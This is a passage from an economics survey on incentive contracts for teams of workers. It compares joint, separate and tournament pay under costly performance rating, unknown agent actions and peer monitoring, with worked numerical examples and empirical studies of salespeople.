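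The effect appears in the repeated example with δ = 0.5, where agents monitor each other and get 0.5 for joint success and nothing for succeeding alone. If s is 0.3, the principal has to pay 0.3 to an agent who succeeds alone. The bonus for joint success stays at 0.5, but expected pay rises from 0.32 to 0.368. When s reaches 0.5, the agent gets 0.5 for any success, which is separate pay, and the principal no longer saves anything through mutual monitoring. Fleckinger and colleagues report that a 2012 paper by Kvaløy and Olsen finds the same tendency in a more complex repeated model.

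The firm may be able to weaken the agents' position by having them produce a joint output instead of separate ones. In *Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts* (2013), Kvaløy and Olsen let agents bargain over what they have produced if the relational contract breaks down. Suppose that agents who bargain get half the value of the output, and that effort a adds a to output at a cost of a²/2. Without a relational contract, an agent with his own output chooses effort of 1/2, which yields a surplus of 0.375. If two agents produce a joint output and split their half, each chooses effort of only 1/4, which yields a surplus of 0.219 per agent. Efficient effort yields 0.5 per agent, so a breakdown reduces surplus per agent by 0.281 with joint output, compared with 0.125 with separate outputs.

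The free-rider problem makes the alternative to cooperation worse, which makes larger bonuses credible. A firm may therefore organise production so that it can see only total output, even if measuring individual output would cost no more. This works only if reorganising later would be expensive. The firm also can no longer reward individual results, and as the team grows, total output becomes a less precise measure of each independent agent's effort.

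## When individual performance data are costly to process

Many firms have plenty of data about each worker but must spend time or money to turn it into a rating. The sixth premise of the theorem on separate pay is that using performance data is free. Li and Yang drop this premise and find that a principal may rate two agents jointly even though neither affects the other's output and no common shock affects both.

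The leading example is a call centre. Recordings of an agent's conversations contain clues about how hard he tries, such as his tone of voice and the customers' mood. Speech analytics software can convert the recordings into a rating such as "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory". Running the software uses server capacity, and the manager can choose which features of a conversation it picks out.

### A price on information

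Before the agent works, the principal commits to a rating system and to a wage for each rating. The system sorts every possible set of performance data into one of a finite number of categories. Her expected cost of getting him to work is

Σ P(A | work) · w(A) + μ · H,

where the sum runs over the categories A. The first part is the expected wage. H is the amount of information in the rating, and μ is the price of a unit of it.

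Li and Yang require H to depend only on the probabilities of the categories and to rise when the principal splits a category in two. One measure that qualifies is the base-2 logarithm of the number of categories, which is one bit for a pass/fail rating and two bits for a four-grade rating. Another is entropy, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right category when the system runs many times. Entropy is lower when some categories are much more likely than others.

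Li and Yang take the data as given and study the cost of processing them. The price μ excludes the cost of recording equipment and other infrastructure, which they call a setup cost because it changes which data exist.

To compare rating systems, they give each set of data x a z-value:

z(x) = 1 − P(x | shirk)/P(x | work).

This is the bracket in Holmström's equation for the best contract. In the running example, it is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a success and 1 − 0.6/0.2 = −2 for a failure. Its average is always zero if the agent works. The z-value of a category is the average over the data in it, and the agent works if

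Σ P(A | work) · u(w(A)) · z(A) ≥ c,

where c is his cost of effort. Apart from the probabilities, the z-values are all that matters for incentives. The principal should therefore never separate two sets of data that have the same z-value, since she would pay for information she cannot use. With one agent, the best system divides the z-values into intervals and pays more for a higher interval. It reduces complicated data to a simple scale of grades.

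### Why two categories mean a team or a tournament

With two agents, the z-values of each set of data, z₁ and z₂, are the coordinates of a point in a plane. Li and Yang prove that the best categories are convex polygons in this plane, so their boundaries are straight lines.

The lines are straight because a z-value enters the principal's calculation in proportion to its size. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be what a little more incentive for each agent is worth to her. If she puts data with z-values z₁ and z₂ into category A, the cost per unit of probability, apart from processing, is

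w₁(A) − λ₁ · u₁(w₁(A)) · z₁ + w₂(A) − λ₂ · u₂(w₂(A)) · z₂.

For any two categories, the points at which this cost differs by a given amount lie on a straight line. The processing cost does not make the line curve, because it depends on how likely each category is, not on which data it contains. The proof swaps small, equally likely sets of data between categories. These swaps leave the processing cost unchanged, and if a category is not convex, at least one of them lowers expected wages.

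If there are only two categories, a single line separates them. Each agent's z-value averages zero over the two, so it is positive in one and negative in the other, unless it is zero in both, in which case he has no incentive. The principal pays him only in the category where it is positive. If that category is the same for both agents, they are paid as a team, since either both are paid or neither is. If the categories differ, exactly one agent is paid, as in a tournament.

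### Group ratings and group pay

Li and Yang compare individual and group contracts, assuming that the agents are technologically independent, with no link or common shock between them.

A group contract can still take two forms. The principal may rate Anna and Ben separately but let Anna's wage depend on Ben's rating. This is never best, because the earlier theorem applies to ratings as it does to outputs. Alternatively, the principal may rate the pair as a whole without finding out how each one did. This can be best, because it requires less information.

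Separate ratings require at least four categories because each agent needs at least two grades, whereas a joint rating needs only two categories. If the processing cost depends only on the number of categories, the saving from a joint rating grows in proportion to μ, while the extra wages it requires stay the same. So once μ is high enough, some two-category contract costs less than every individual contract.

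The salespeople Rees and colleagues studied do not fit this explanation well. Their pay depended on joint performance as well as individual sales figures, and for independent agents that combination is suboptimal no matter how much it costs to process individual data.

### A worked case

Li and Yang work through an example in which an agent's z-value is uniformly distributed between −1/2 and 1/2 if he works. The best possible data are then twice as likely if he works as if he shirks. His utility from a wage w is √w, working lowers his utility by 1, wages cannot be negative, and there is no participation constraint.

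Suppose he passes with probability π, and the average z-value among passes is z. To make him work, a pass must give him a utility of 1/(πz), so it must pay 1/(πz)². The expected wage is

π · 1/(πz)² = 1/(πz²).

With a pass mark at z = 1/6, the agent passes a third of the time, and his average z when he passes is 1/3. His expected wage is 1/(1/3 × 1/9) = 27, the lowest possible with a single pass mark. The total for two agents with separate pass marks is 54. Three grades would lower the expected wage per agent only to 25, and infinitely many only to 24.

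Under the best team pass mark, both agents pass if z₁ + z₂ is at least 1/4. On a graph, the passing region is a right-angled triangle in the top corner of a square, with two sides of length 3/4. Its area is 9/32, so the agents pass about 28% of the time, and each one's average z-value in the triangle is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The expected wage is 1/(9/32 × 1/16) = 56.9 per agent, or 113.8 for both. This is about twice the expected wage with separate marks, because a pass is less common and is weaker evidence of each agent's effort.

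If μ is the price per bit and the number of bits is the logarithm of the number of categories, separate marks cost 54 + 2μ and the team mark costs 113.8 + μ. The team mark is cheaper when μ exceeds 59.8.

However, Li and Yang compare only the cheapest two-category contract with the cheapest individual one, and leave out contracts with three categories. Their comparison shows that group evaluation can be better, but not the point at which it becomes better. Suppose the principal gives a prize to the agent with the higher z-value if that value is above 0.174, and to nobody otherwise. This contract needs only three categories, and expected wages are 60.7. It is the same kind of modified tournament that Levin found best when a principal's promises are hard to believe.

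| Rating system | Categories | Expected wages | Total, μ = 10 | Total, μ = 40 | Total, μ = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pass marks | 4 | 54.0 | 74 | 134 | 294 |
| Prize for the better agent, if above a bar | 3 | 60.7 | 77 | 124 | 251 |
| Team pass mark | 2 | 113.8 | 124 | 154 | 234 |
| Tournament with no bar | 2 | 144.0 | 154 | 184 | 264 |

The prize beats separate marks once μ exceeds about 16, and the team mark beats the prize only above about 91. Group evaluation therefore becomes worthwhile at a much lower μ than the comparison between two and four categories suggests, and it first takes the form of RPE.

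The thresholds also depend on how information is measured. If H is entropy and the principal adjusts the pass marks as μ rises, the team mark becomes better than separate marks at a μ of about 100 instead of 60. The threshold is higher because the principal can greatly reduce the entropy of separate ratings by making passes rare. At a μ of about 100, an agent with his own pass mark would pass about 11% of the time instead of a third.

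#### How expensive must processing be?

In the uniform case, processing individual data has to be very expensive for a team mark to be the better choice. When μ is 16, separate ratings cost 32, about 60% of what the agents earn. When μ is 91, getting both agents to work under a team mark costs about 205, although a principal who could see effort would pay only 2. Li and Yang look for the cheapest way to make both agents work and do not ask whether their work is worth the cost. With μ still at 91, the principal could motivate Anna alone for 118, so Ben's effort would have to be worth another 87 to justify motivating him too.

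Much lower processing costs are enough in the earlier example with square-root utility, an outside option of 1 and a success rate of 80%. There, separate pay costs 2.96 for the pair. Suppose the principal always checks Anna's result but checks Ben's only if Anna has succeeded. Anna's pay stays the same, and Ben gets

- 1.76 if both succeed,
- 0.49 if Anna succeeds and he fails,
- 1.44 if Anna fails.

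Ben still has just enough reason to work, and expected wages rise only to 2.97. Because this contract uses three categories instead of four, it is cheaper overall than separate pay once μ exceeds about 0.024. At that value, producing separate ratings would cost less than 2% of wages. Once μ exceeds 0.154, recording only whether both agents succeeded is cheaper still, even though it raises expected wages to 3.06. If the agents were risk-neutral, a bonus for joint success would cost no more in wages than separate bonuses, so any processing cost would make the joint bonus cheaper.

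A joint rating becomes less attractive as the group grows. In the uniform case, a single pass mark for ten agents would require expected wages of nearly 3,000, compared with 270 for ten separate marks. The single mark would save nine bits, so it would be worthwhile only if μ were at least about 300. Processing costs therefore explain ratings of pairs and small crews better than they explain a bonus shared by a whole department.

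### Does a joint rating save any processing?

The argument depends on the assumption that the cost of a rating comes from the information in the result. The call centre's software has to analyse both agents' conversations to decide whether z₁ + z₂ exceeds 1/4. It then has a score for each agent, and comparing each score with 1/6 would cost almost nothing more. A team pass mark therefore saves little if most of the expense lies in analysing the raw data.

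Li and Yang justify their cost function by the number of steps it takes to find the right category. Whether a pair did well then counts as a single question, no harder to answer than whether one worker did well. This is plausible when someone can observe the joint result directly. A manager may know that a night shift went smoothly without knowing who contributed what. It is also plausible when the main effort lies in agreeing on a grade and defending it, since a joint grade requires one discussion instead of two.

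The advantage of checking Ben only if Anna succeeds depends on this assumption. The contract lets the principal skip a fifth of Ben's results, but if her costs depend on the number of results she checks, she could skip the same share by lottery. Ben's wages, his incentives and the principal's savings would be the same, and his pay would not depend on Anna. Linking his pay to Anna's result helps only because it saves a category. In their main model, Li and Yang rule out ratings that depend on chance because employees might appeal, sue or leave. Ben might object just as strongly to a wage that depends on whether Anna succeeded.

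Li and Yang acknowledge that their cost function suits data processing but may not suit the cost of running experiments in general. In Holmström's orchard, the expense of providing and weighing a second crate is a cost of creating data. This cost can also justify group pay, but it requires a different model, in which the principal pays for each measurement.

### Older arguments about costly measurement

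Li and Yang present their result as a formal version of an idea they attribute to Alchian and Demsetz and to Lazear and Rosen, that the main incentive system should be a team or a tournament when individual evaluation is too costly. Their result captures only part of Alchian and Demsetz's idea, which concerned team production where individual contributions can't be separated. In Li and Yang's comparison, contributions are perfectly separable, and the only obstacle is the cost of separating them.

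Lazear and Rosen argue that ranking two people takes less information than measuring what each produced. In their model, piece rates and tournaments work equally well for risk-neutral workers, so the choice between them depends on which has lower measurement costs. They expect piece rates for salespeople, whose output is easy to observe, and tournaments for corporate executives. A chief executive's output is their effect on the whole company's profits, and the company cannot try out every candidate in the job, but it can compare how candidates performed in lower positions.

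This argument is more persuasive than a count of categories when people can compare two performances without scoring either. In the worked case, the ranking has no such advantage. A tournament with no minimum standard carries one bit of information, the same as a team pass mark, and requires higher wages. Lazear and Rosen would say that the tournament's bit is easier to obtain, but a cost function that depends only on probabilities cannot reflect this.

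### A limited number of measurements

In *Monitoring Teams*, Halac, Kremer and Winter study a principal who can make only a limited number of measurements. The agents are independent and risk-neutral, and they are divided into groups. For each group, the principal sees only whether all its members succeeded. As in the running example, individual measurement is worth nothing to her if she can count on the agents to play the equilibrium she prefers.

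Individual measurement becomes valuable if the principal wants work to be the only equilibrium, because one agent in each pair must then be willing to work even if the other shirks. In the running example, that agent gets 0.80 and his colleague gets 0.40. Their total pay is 1.20, compared with 0.80 under separate measurement, so the principal should be willing to pay up to 0.40 for a second measurement.

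The cost rises quickly with the size of the group. Four agents cost 1.60 if the principal measures each one separately, 2.40 if she measures two pairs, and 6.00 if she measures all four together. A group of three and a single agent also take two measurements but would cost 3.20, so she should form groups of equal size.

If the agents differ in their cost of effort, the principal should pair low-cost agents with high-cost ones. Suppose effort costs two agents 0.2 each and the other two 0.3 each. Mixed pairs cost her 2.80, compared with 3.00 for pairs with equal costs. In a mixed pair, the low-cost agent gets the higher markup over his cost of effort, which makes it safe for the other to work. *Monitoring Teams* notes that a large garment manufacturer in India matched managers and workers in a similar way, although the work there had production complementarities.

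The principal may also need fewer measurements if the agents can see each other. Gershkov and Winter (2015), in *Formal versus Informal Monitoring in Teams*, find that peer monitoring substitutes for the principal's own monitoring when the agents' efforts are complements, but that her best level of monitoring does not depend on what the agents see when their efforts are substitutes.

### What cheaper data processing should do

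A fall in μ should make ratings more informative and expected wages lower. Li and Yang derive this by comparing the principal's choices at two prices. Let her choose expected wages W and information H when the price is μ, and W′ and H′ when it is a higher price μ′. Each choice must be the cheaper one at its own price:

W + μH ≤ W′ + μH′ and W′ + μ′H′ ≤ W + μ′H.

Adding the two inequalities gives (μ′ − μ)(H − H′) ≥ 0, so H is at least as large as H′. The first inequality then implies that W is no larger than W′. If the processing cost depends on the number of categories, there are also at least as many categories at the lower price as at the higher one.

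If processing costs lead firms to use group pay, then among firms with similar technology, those that process data at lower cost should rely less on group evaluation. Most other reasons for group pay do not imply this, so it can be used to test for the role of processing costs. Li and Yang cite survey evidence from Bloom and Van Reenen that is consistent with this prediction.

The prediction describes a general trend, and the change need not be smooth. An individual contract for two agents needs a number of categories that is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1, such as 4, 6 or 9, so a contract with five categories must involve some group evaluation. In the uniform case, the principal could give Anna three possible grades if Ben fails but only two if he passes. This contract requires expected wages of 52.6 and beats every individual contract when μ is between about 3.1 and 4.3.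 As μ falls from a high level, the principal can thus switch from group to individual evaluation and briefly back again. The difference in cost is tiny, but the switch back means that one cannot tell from the number of categories alone whether a firm evaluates people individually.

The predicted decline in group pay concerns independent agents whom the principal rates together only to save on processing costs. Other kinds of group pay should not disappear as those costs fall. If two agents share a common shock, better data on both make it easier to filter the shock out of their pay, so RPE may become more common. If one agent's effort affects another's results, better data make those results more useful evidence of that effort.

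Li and Yang leave open how a principal should monitor people over a long employment relationship when monitoring is costly but flexible. Dai, Wang and Yang (2020), in *Dynamic Contracting with Flexible Monitoring*, study this for one agent and a principal with limited monitoring capacity. She can look for evidence that he worked and reward him, or look for evidence that he shirked and punish him. When the agent has little to gain from the rest of the relationship, she looks only for evidence of work. Once what he stands to gain exceeds a threshold, she looks mainly for evidence of shirking, because he now has something to lose. With several agents, she would also have to decide whom to monitor. If she focused on the agent with the most to lose, one agent's record could affect how closely she monitored another, even if their work was independent.

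## When the principal does not know what the agents can do

The models so far assume that the principal knows everything an agent could do, even if she cannot see what he does. Few sales managers know that much. Anna and Ben's manager knows that they can follow the company's call script, but they may discover easier ways to sell that she has never thought of, some nearly as good as the script and others much worse. The seventh premise of the theorem on separate pay rules out such unknown actions. Kambhampati drops that premise, keeps the agents technologically independent, and finds that the principal should link their pay.

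### Ranking contracts by their guaranteed profit

Kambhampati builds on a 2015 paper by Gabriel Carroll about a principal with a single agent. The principal knows some of the actions the agent can take, but not what others he might have or how likely he is to have them. She judges each contract by its guarantee, the lowest expected profit it could give her whatever those other actions are, and picks the contract with the highest guarantee.

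The agent might have an action that costs him nothing and always fails, but this does not reduce every guarantee to zero, because he would not choose that action if his contract made working more attractive. Suppose he gets a share α of his output, and the principal knows of an action that produces p₀ on average and costs him c₀. He will take some other action, with average output p and cost c, only if

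αp − c ≥ αp₀ − c₀.

Since c cannot be negative, p must be at least p₀ − c₀/α. The principal keeps the rest of the output, so her guarantee is

(1 − α)(p₀ − c₀/α),

which is highest at α = √(c₀/p₀). Carroll proved that no other kind of contract has a higher guarantee, which may help to explain why simple commissions are so common. A bonus for reaching a target is riskier, because the agent may know a cheap way to reach the target that is worth little to the principal.

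In Kambhampati's example, a success is worth 1 and the known action always succeeds, at a cost of 1/4. The best bonus for success is then 1/2. In the worst case, the agent has a costless shortcut that succeeds just over half the time. He takes it, leaving the principal a profit of about 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The best bonus is also 0.5 in the running example if a success is worth 1 and the principal knows only that the agent can work. The worst case is then a costless action that succeeds just over 40% of the time, which is almost the same as shirking in that example.

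### Why joint pay can guarantee more

Now suppose there are two such agents, Anna and Ben, each with the same known action and the same possible shortcut. The principal pays each agent 1/2 only when both succeed, instead of 1/2 for every success. If Ben works, he succeeds for certain, so Anna's incentives are the same as before, and a costless shortcut tempts her only if it succeeds more than half the time. But if both agents take a shortcut that succeeds just over half the time, they succeed together only about a quarter of the time. Each then earns about 1/8 on average instead of 1/4, and the guarantee rises to 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8 per agent.

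The same reasoning favors the joint bonus in the running example. A separate bonus of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.625 for joint success cost the same if both agents work, but if both shirk, the separate bonus costs 0.20 per agent and the joint bonus costs 0.10.

Joint pay helps here because it lowers the wage bill when both agents are less productive than the principal had planned, which is when her profit is lowest. It helps even though Ben's failure is not evidence that Anna shirked and neither agent monitors or helps the other.

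### How agents can undercut each other

The guarantee of 3/8 assumes that the agents have at most one shortcut. Suppose they have two. The first costs 1/8 and succeeds just over 3/4 of the time, and the second costs nothing and succeeds just over 5/12 of the time.

If Anna expects Ben to work, a success is worth 1/2 to her. The first shortcut saves her 1/8 and lowers her expected bonus by slightly less than that, so she takes it, and so does Ben. Each then expects the other to succeed only about 3/4 of the time, so a success is worth only 3/8. Moving to the second shortcut saves another 1/8 and lowers the chance of success by about 1/3, which reduces the expected bonus by slightly less than 1/3 × 3/8 = 1/8. Both agents therefore take the second shortcut and succeed less often than in the earlier worst case. With separate bonuses of 1/2, they would have no reason to take the second shortcut,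 because a success would always be worth 1/2.

With more shortcuts, undercutting goes further. If there are ten, each saving the same additional cost, the agents can end up succeeding only a quarter of the time. The principal's profit is then about 0.22 per agent, less than the profit guaranteed by separate pay. As the number of shortcuts grows, the profit this contract guarantees falls to zero.

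Kambhampati describes the process with a differential equation. Let t be the effort cost an agent has saved so far, and p(t) the lowest chance of success to which undercutting could have brought both agents by then. Then p(0) = p₀ and

p′(t) = −1/[p(t) · w(H, H) + (1 − p(t)) · w(H, L)].

The expression in brackets is the value of a success to an agent whose colleague succeeds with probability p(t). An agent will take a shortcut that saves a small amount of effort if it lowers his chance of success by no more than the saving divided by that value. Under separate pay the value is constant, so p falls in a straight line and ends at p₀ − c₀/w, however many shortcuts there are. Under joint pay the value falls along with p, so each further saving lowers the chance of success by more than the last. If the agents earn a bonus of 1/2 only when both succeed, the solution is p(t)² = 1 − 4t, and p reaches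 zero when the agents have saved the whole effort cost of 1/4.

The principal can limit the undercutting by still paying something to an agent who succeeds alone. In the table, the bonus for joint success stays at 0.5 while the bonus for succeeding alone falls.

| Bonus for succeeding alone | Guarantee per agent, one shortcut | Lowest chance of success, any number of shortcuts | Guarantee per agent, any number of shortcuts |
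|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (separate pay) | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.4 | 0.275 | 0.47 | 0.261 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.44 | 0.267 |
| 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.39 | 0.265 |
| 0.1 | 0.350 | 0.31 | 0.240 |
| 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

A small shift towards joint pay raises the guarantee because it saves more in wages than it loses in output. If the principal lowers the bonus for succeeding alone by a small amount ε, the lowest chance of success falls by about ε/4. Each success is worth 1/2 to her after wages, so she loses about ε/8. But in the worst case each agent succeeds alone about a quarter of the time, so she saves about ε/4 in wages.

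The principal can do better still by raising the bonus for joint success. According to *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, the best contract in this example that treats both agents alike pays each of them 2/3 if both succeed and nothing otherwise. The larger bonus stops the undercutting at a success rate of 1/2 and guarantees the principal 1/3 per agent. A bonus above 2/3 would lower the guarantee, because the agents might be able to succeed every time at no cost, which would leave her with less than 1/3 per agent.

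This contract depends only on whether both agents succeed, so the principal gains nothing from knowing which agent succeeded when only one does. Kambhampati's numerical results suggest this holds whenever work produces a large enough surplus. When the surplus is small, the best contract also rewards an agent who succeeds alone.

### The anti-informativeness principle

Kambhampati's first theorem extends the advantage of joint pay to any number of risk-neutral agents with limited liability and to many levels of output. The agents' outputs must be independent, and each agent must have a known action that produces more than it costs. Known actions must also cost the agents something. The theorem states that some contract of the form

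wᵢ = (φᵢ + βᵢ · average output of the other agents) · yᵢ,

with φᵢ and βᵢ positive, has a higher guarantee than any set of separate contracts, provided that the principal can count on the agents to play the equilibrium she prefers. Each agent gets a commission on his own output at a rate that rises with his colleagues' output. Kambhampati calls this result an "anti-informativeness principle", because a colleague's output belongs in the contract even though it provides no information about the agent's action.

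The proof uses a more cautious contract than the ones above. In the example, the principal could pay 0.4 for succeeding alone and 0.6 for joint success. Whatever Anna expects of Ben, a success is worth at least 0.4 to her, so she will choose an action that succeeds at least 37.5% of the time. Ben can work this out, so a success is worth at least 0.475 to him, and he will choose an action that succeeds at least 47% of the time. Repeating the argument raises the lower limit to 50%, the same as the worst case under the best separate contract. The average bonus for success is then 0.5, which also matches that contract.

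This contract therefore guarantees the principal 0.25 per agent, as much as separate pay, even if the agents play the equilibrium that is worst for her. It guarantees about 0.27 if they play the one she prefers. Kambhampati shows that joint pay is strictly better as long as she gives the better equilibrium any weight. It is also strictly better if the agents avoid outcomes that are worse for all of them.

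The first theorem also covers agents whose shortcuts differ, so its result does not depend on a shared shortcut, which might be seen as a common shock.

#### The best symmetric contract

The second theorem identifies the kind of contract with the highest guarantee, but under narrower conditions:

- There are two agents, and each either succeeds or fails.
- Both agents have the same set of actions, including the unknown ones.
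- The principal must offer both the same contract.
- The agents play the equilibrium she prefers.

Under these conditions, a best contract exists, and every best contract is a JPE contract that pays nothing for failure and more for joint success than for succeeding alone.

RPE cannot do better than separate pay in this setting. Kambhampati illustrates the reason with a single costless shortcut. Under RPE, a success is worth less to Anna when Ben is more likely to succeed, and he is more likely to succeed when he works. So if she prefers the shortcut when Ben also takes it, she prefers it even more when he works. Both therefore take it, and the principal earns the same profit as under a separate bonus equal to the average reward for success when both take the shortcut.

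Suppose the principal pays an agent 0.6 for succeeding alone and 0.4 for succeeding jointly. If both agents have a shortcut that succeeds just over half the time, they take it and earn about 0.5 per success. The principal's profit is then about 0.25 per agent, the same amount she is guaranteed by paying a bonus of 0.5 based only on each agent's own success. Relative performance evaluation would save her money if both agents worked, but she pays more per success when both shirk.

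The requirement to offer both agents the same contract also matters. If work costs 3/4 instead of 1/4, separate, unequal bonuses guarantee the principal more than the best symmetric JPE contract does. This is possible because both agents have the same available actions, so any shortcut open to one is open to the other, which limits the bad outcomes the principal must guard against. Kambhampati notes that the advantage of unequal treatment disappears if the agents' actions can differ.

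### When the agents might also affect each other

Kambhampati's principal is unsure what Anna and Ben can do but knows that neither can affect the other's results. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022) removes this restriction. The agents may have any actions besides the known ones, including ways to help, sabotage or steal from each other. The principal then gets the best guarantee by paying each agent a fixed share of the value the team produces.

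The working paper *Robust Incentives for Teams* (2017) uses a tournament to show how other contracts can fail. Suppose each agent can claim credit for the other's work at no cost. An agent who does this alone is sure to win the prize, but if both do it, they produce nothing and split the prize. In the only equilibrium, both claim credit, so the principal pays the full prize and gets no output.

Separate bonuses are vulnerable too, because each agent would rather be the one who succeeds. Dai and Toikka prove that whenever a contract leaves agents with different preferences over results, it guarantees the principal no more than paying them nothing would. In the worst case, each agent pursues his own gain at the other's expense until the team produces almost nothing.

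To rule this out, each agent's pay must rise and fall in proportion to the others' pay. A bonus for joint success meets this condition, since either both agents get it or neither does. But the principal gains from a single success and the agents do not, so their interests still conflict. Paying the agents a fixed share of the team's total value also removes this conflict.

The free-rider problem remains. Suppose two partners split their whole output, with fixed shares α₁ and α₂. Dai and Toikka show that such partners always have an equilibrium that maximises

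expected output − c₁/α₁ − c₂/α₂.

New actions can raise this maximum but cannot lower it, so its value at the known actions is a lower limit on expected output. If positive, that value is also the surplus the partners can guarantee. Suppose each partner can succeed with certainty at a cost of 1/4 and each success is worth 1. An equal split then guarantees a surplus of 2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 1, compared with 1.5 if both take the known action. With the best shares, the guarantee is positive only if output from the known actions exceeds (√c₁ + √c₂)². If work cost each partner 0.6, this threshold would be 2.4. The known actions would still produce a surplus of 0.8, but no way of sharing the output would guarantee a positive surplus.

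Fixed shares of team output are a poor choice if the principal knows that her agents are independent. Paying Anna a share of Ben's output then costs the principal money without changing Anna's incentives. In Kambhampati's example, the best such contract gives each agent about 35% of their combined output and guarantees the principal 0.09 per agent, compared with 0.25 under separate pay and 0.33 under the best joint bonus.

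Kambhampati considers the two results complementary, since both favour joint pay. But they differ on what form it should take and on separate pay, which does well in his model but guarantees the principal nothing in Dai and Toikka's. A principal who plans for the worst therefore has to judge what the agents might be able to do. Kambhampati's assumption of independent agents is plausible for salespeople in distant territories, but Dai and Toikka's assumption is safer for colleagues who can take each other's customers.

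### Should the principal plan for the worst?

A higher guarantee can reduce what the principal keeps when the worst case doesn't happen. If Anna and Ben simply work, she keeps 0.50 per agent under separate pay but 0.33 under the contract with the best guarantee. She gives up 0.17 in that case to raise her guarantee by 0.08.

A moderate team component does not have this drawback. Paying 0.5 for joint success and 0.3 for succeeding alone costs the same as separate pay if both agents work, as the principal expects, and raises the guarantee slightly, from 0.25 to 0.267. Kambhampati suggests a similar motive for the mix of individual and group pay among the salespeople Rees and colleagues studied.

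Planning for the worst also makes more sense when one contract has to serve many situations. Dai and Toikka give the example of a large airline's cabin crews, whose members, aircraft and passengers change from flight to flight. The airline cannot write a new contract for each flight, so it may want one that works tolerably well on all of them.

#### Asking the agents

The agents know which actions they can take, so the principal could ask them and tailor the contract to their answers. With a single agent, this does not improve the guarantee, as Dai and Toikka report from Carroll's paper. With two agents, she can ask each separately and pay them both nothing if their answers differ. It is then an equilibrium for both to tell the truth, and the principal can use the best contract for the actions they have.

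Kambhampati excludes such schemes because his principal wants to avoid changing the contract whenever circumstances change. Dai and Toikka point out that the scheme also depends on the agents playing the truthful equilibrium, since their answers would still match if both told the same lie. Dai and Toikka leave open what the principal could achieve if she could not rely on that equilibrium, and Kambhampati leaves open whether she could gain by offering the agents a menu of contracts.

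#### Uncertainty about colleagues

The principal may worry less about unknown actions than about whether the agents will trust each other to work. *Monitoring Team Members* (Camboni and Porcellacchia, 2022) studies this problem for workers whose efforts are complements. Using both individual and team measures would minimise the workers' rents, but a team bonus makes each worker's pay depend on colleagues who might shirk. The paper finds that the firm typically pays some workers for individual performance alone, even though this ignores useful information. Robustness to this uncertainty therefore favours less team pay, while robustness to unknown actions favours more.

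#### A principal with beliefs about the unknown

If the principal has a belief about how likely a shortcut is, she can maximise expected profit instead of her guarantee. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* shows that her best contract then depends on that belief. If the agents probably have a costless shortcut that is nearly as productive as work, she should pay them nothing and let them take it. If they probably have no shortcut, joint pay can again beat separate pay.

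In the running example, suppose a success is worth 1 and there is a 10% chance that both agents have a shortcut that takes no effort and succeeds 40% of the time. Otherwise, their only alternative to work is to do nothing, which always fails. The best separate bonus is 0.25, just enough to make them work when they have no shortcut. When they have one, they take it and earn an expected 0.10 each. A bonus of 0.3125 for joint success leads to the same actions and the same expected pay when they work, but reduces expected pay to 0.05 each when they take the shortcut. The principal's expected profit per agent rises from 0.570 to 0.575.

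The gain is small, and it depends on both agents having the shortcut at the same time. Ben's failure makes it more likely that both agents had a shortcut, so their results are correlated from the principal's point of view, even though they are independent given the agents' actions. If each agent had a separate 10% chance of a shortcut, and neither knew whether the other had one, Ben would succeed 76% of the time whatever Anna did. The theorem on separate pay would then apply again, and linking their pay would save nothing.

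## What firms do and how workers respond

The salespeople whose joint pay has been a puzzle since the first section come from a study by Rees, Zax and Herries, *Interdependence in Worker Productivity* (2003), which uses one company's monthly sales records. Kambhampati gives the pay formula. For those with joint pay, the part of monthly income that depended on performance was

0.7 · f(own sales/own target) + 0.3 · g(group sales/group target).

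Both f and g start at zero, rise with sales and jump at certain points. Their exact shape is confidential.

The missing details matter because they determine what the group part costs. Suppose that in the running example two agents form a group, and the principal makes the whole bonus just large enough for both to work. Each agent's expected pay is then

- 0.40 if the group part pays out only when both succeed,
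- 0.47 if it rises in proportion to the number of successes,
- 0.56 if it pays out in full when at least one succeeds.

The first version costs the same as separate pay. The other two cost more because they reward an agent for a colleague's success even when the agent has failed. Kambhampati's argument for joint pay also requires a demanding group target, because a colleague's success must increase what an agent gains from succeeding. Knowing that the company used joint pay, and with what weights, is therefore not enough to tell whether the scheme fits Kambhampati's theory.

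Rees and colleagues study how co-workers' sales affect one another. They find important connections between co-workers' productivity and name four possible sources: the group part of pay, peer pressure, common supervisors and exchanges of information. They rule out technological interdependence, but they use the term more narrowly than this report does. Here, a supervisor who raises everyone's sales counts as a common productivity shock, and a salesperson who passes on a useful tip creates a technological link. If either explanation is right, the salespeople worked alone but were not technologically independent. A shared supervisor is a reason to base pay on how salespeople perform relative to one another, while an exchange of tips is a reason to pay a team bonus.

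The salespeople with the strongest individual incentives seemed least sensitive to their colleagues' productivity, while those with no individual incentives responded to it most clearly. Rees and colleagues conclude that peer pressure must strongly influence the second group. That is plausible, but the two groups may also have differed in their jobs or experience, unless the company assigned contracts at random. The pressure may also have come from the group bonus, in which case it would disappear under separate pay.

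### Why group pay does not reveal its reason

Colleagues' results can be correlated even if none of them influences another. In the earlier linear model of a regional slump, where the shared shock and each agent's own luck had the same variance, an economist comparing months would find that Anna sold half a unit more for every extra unit Ben sold, though neither affected the other. Results would also be correlated if the company put its best people in the same office. If Anna and Ben did influence each other, the comparison would not show how much each affected the other.

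Firms make the problem harder by choosing pay and the organisation of work together. A manager who wants people to help each other has reason to pay them as a team, seat them together and tell them how the team is doing. Aakvik, Hansen and Torsvik (2013), in *Dynamic Peer Effects in Sales Teams*, study an example of this at an insurance company's customer service centre. The salespeople work in teams of 8 to 12 and receive a bonus that depends on both their own sales and the team's. Every Monday the team leaders announce each person's sales for the previous week and the team average. If a salesperson sells more after a week in which her colleagues did well, she may want to keep up with them or to earn the team bonus, or the company may have a product that is easy to sell that month.

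The table shows how different connections between agents would appear in the data if effort varied from month to month.

| What connects the agents | Are results related under separate pay? | Are results related under team pay? | Must agents see each other's effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort that affects a colleague's output | Yes | Yes | No |
| A common shock | Yes | Yes | No |
| Help that agents give only if it pays | No | Yes | No |
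| Mutual monitoring in repeated work | No | Yes | Yes |
| Peer pressure that does not depend on pay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
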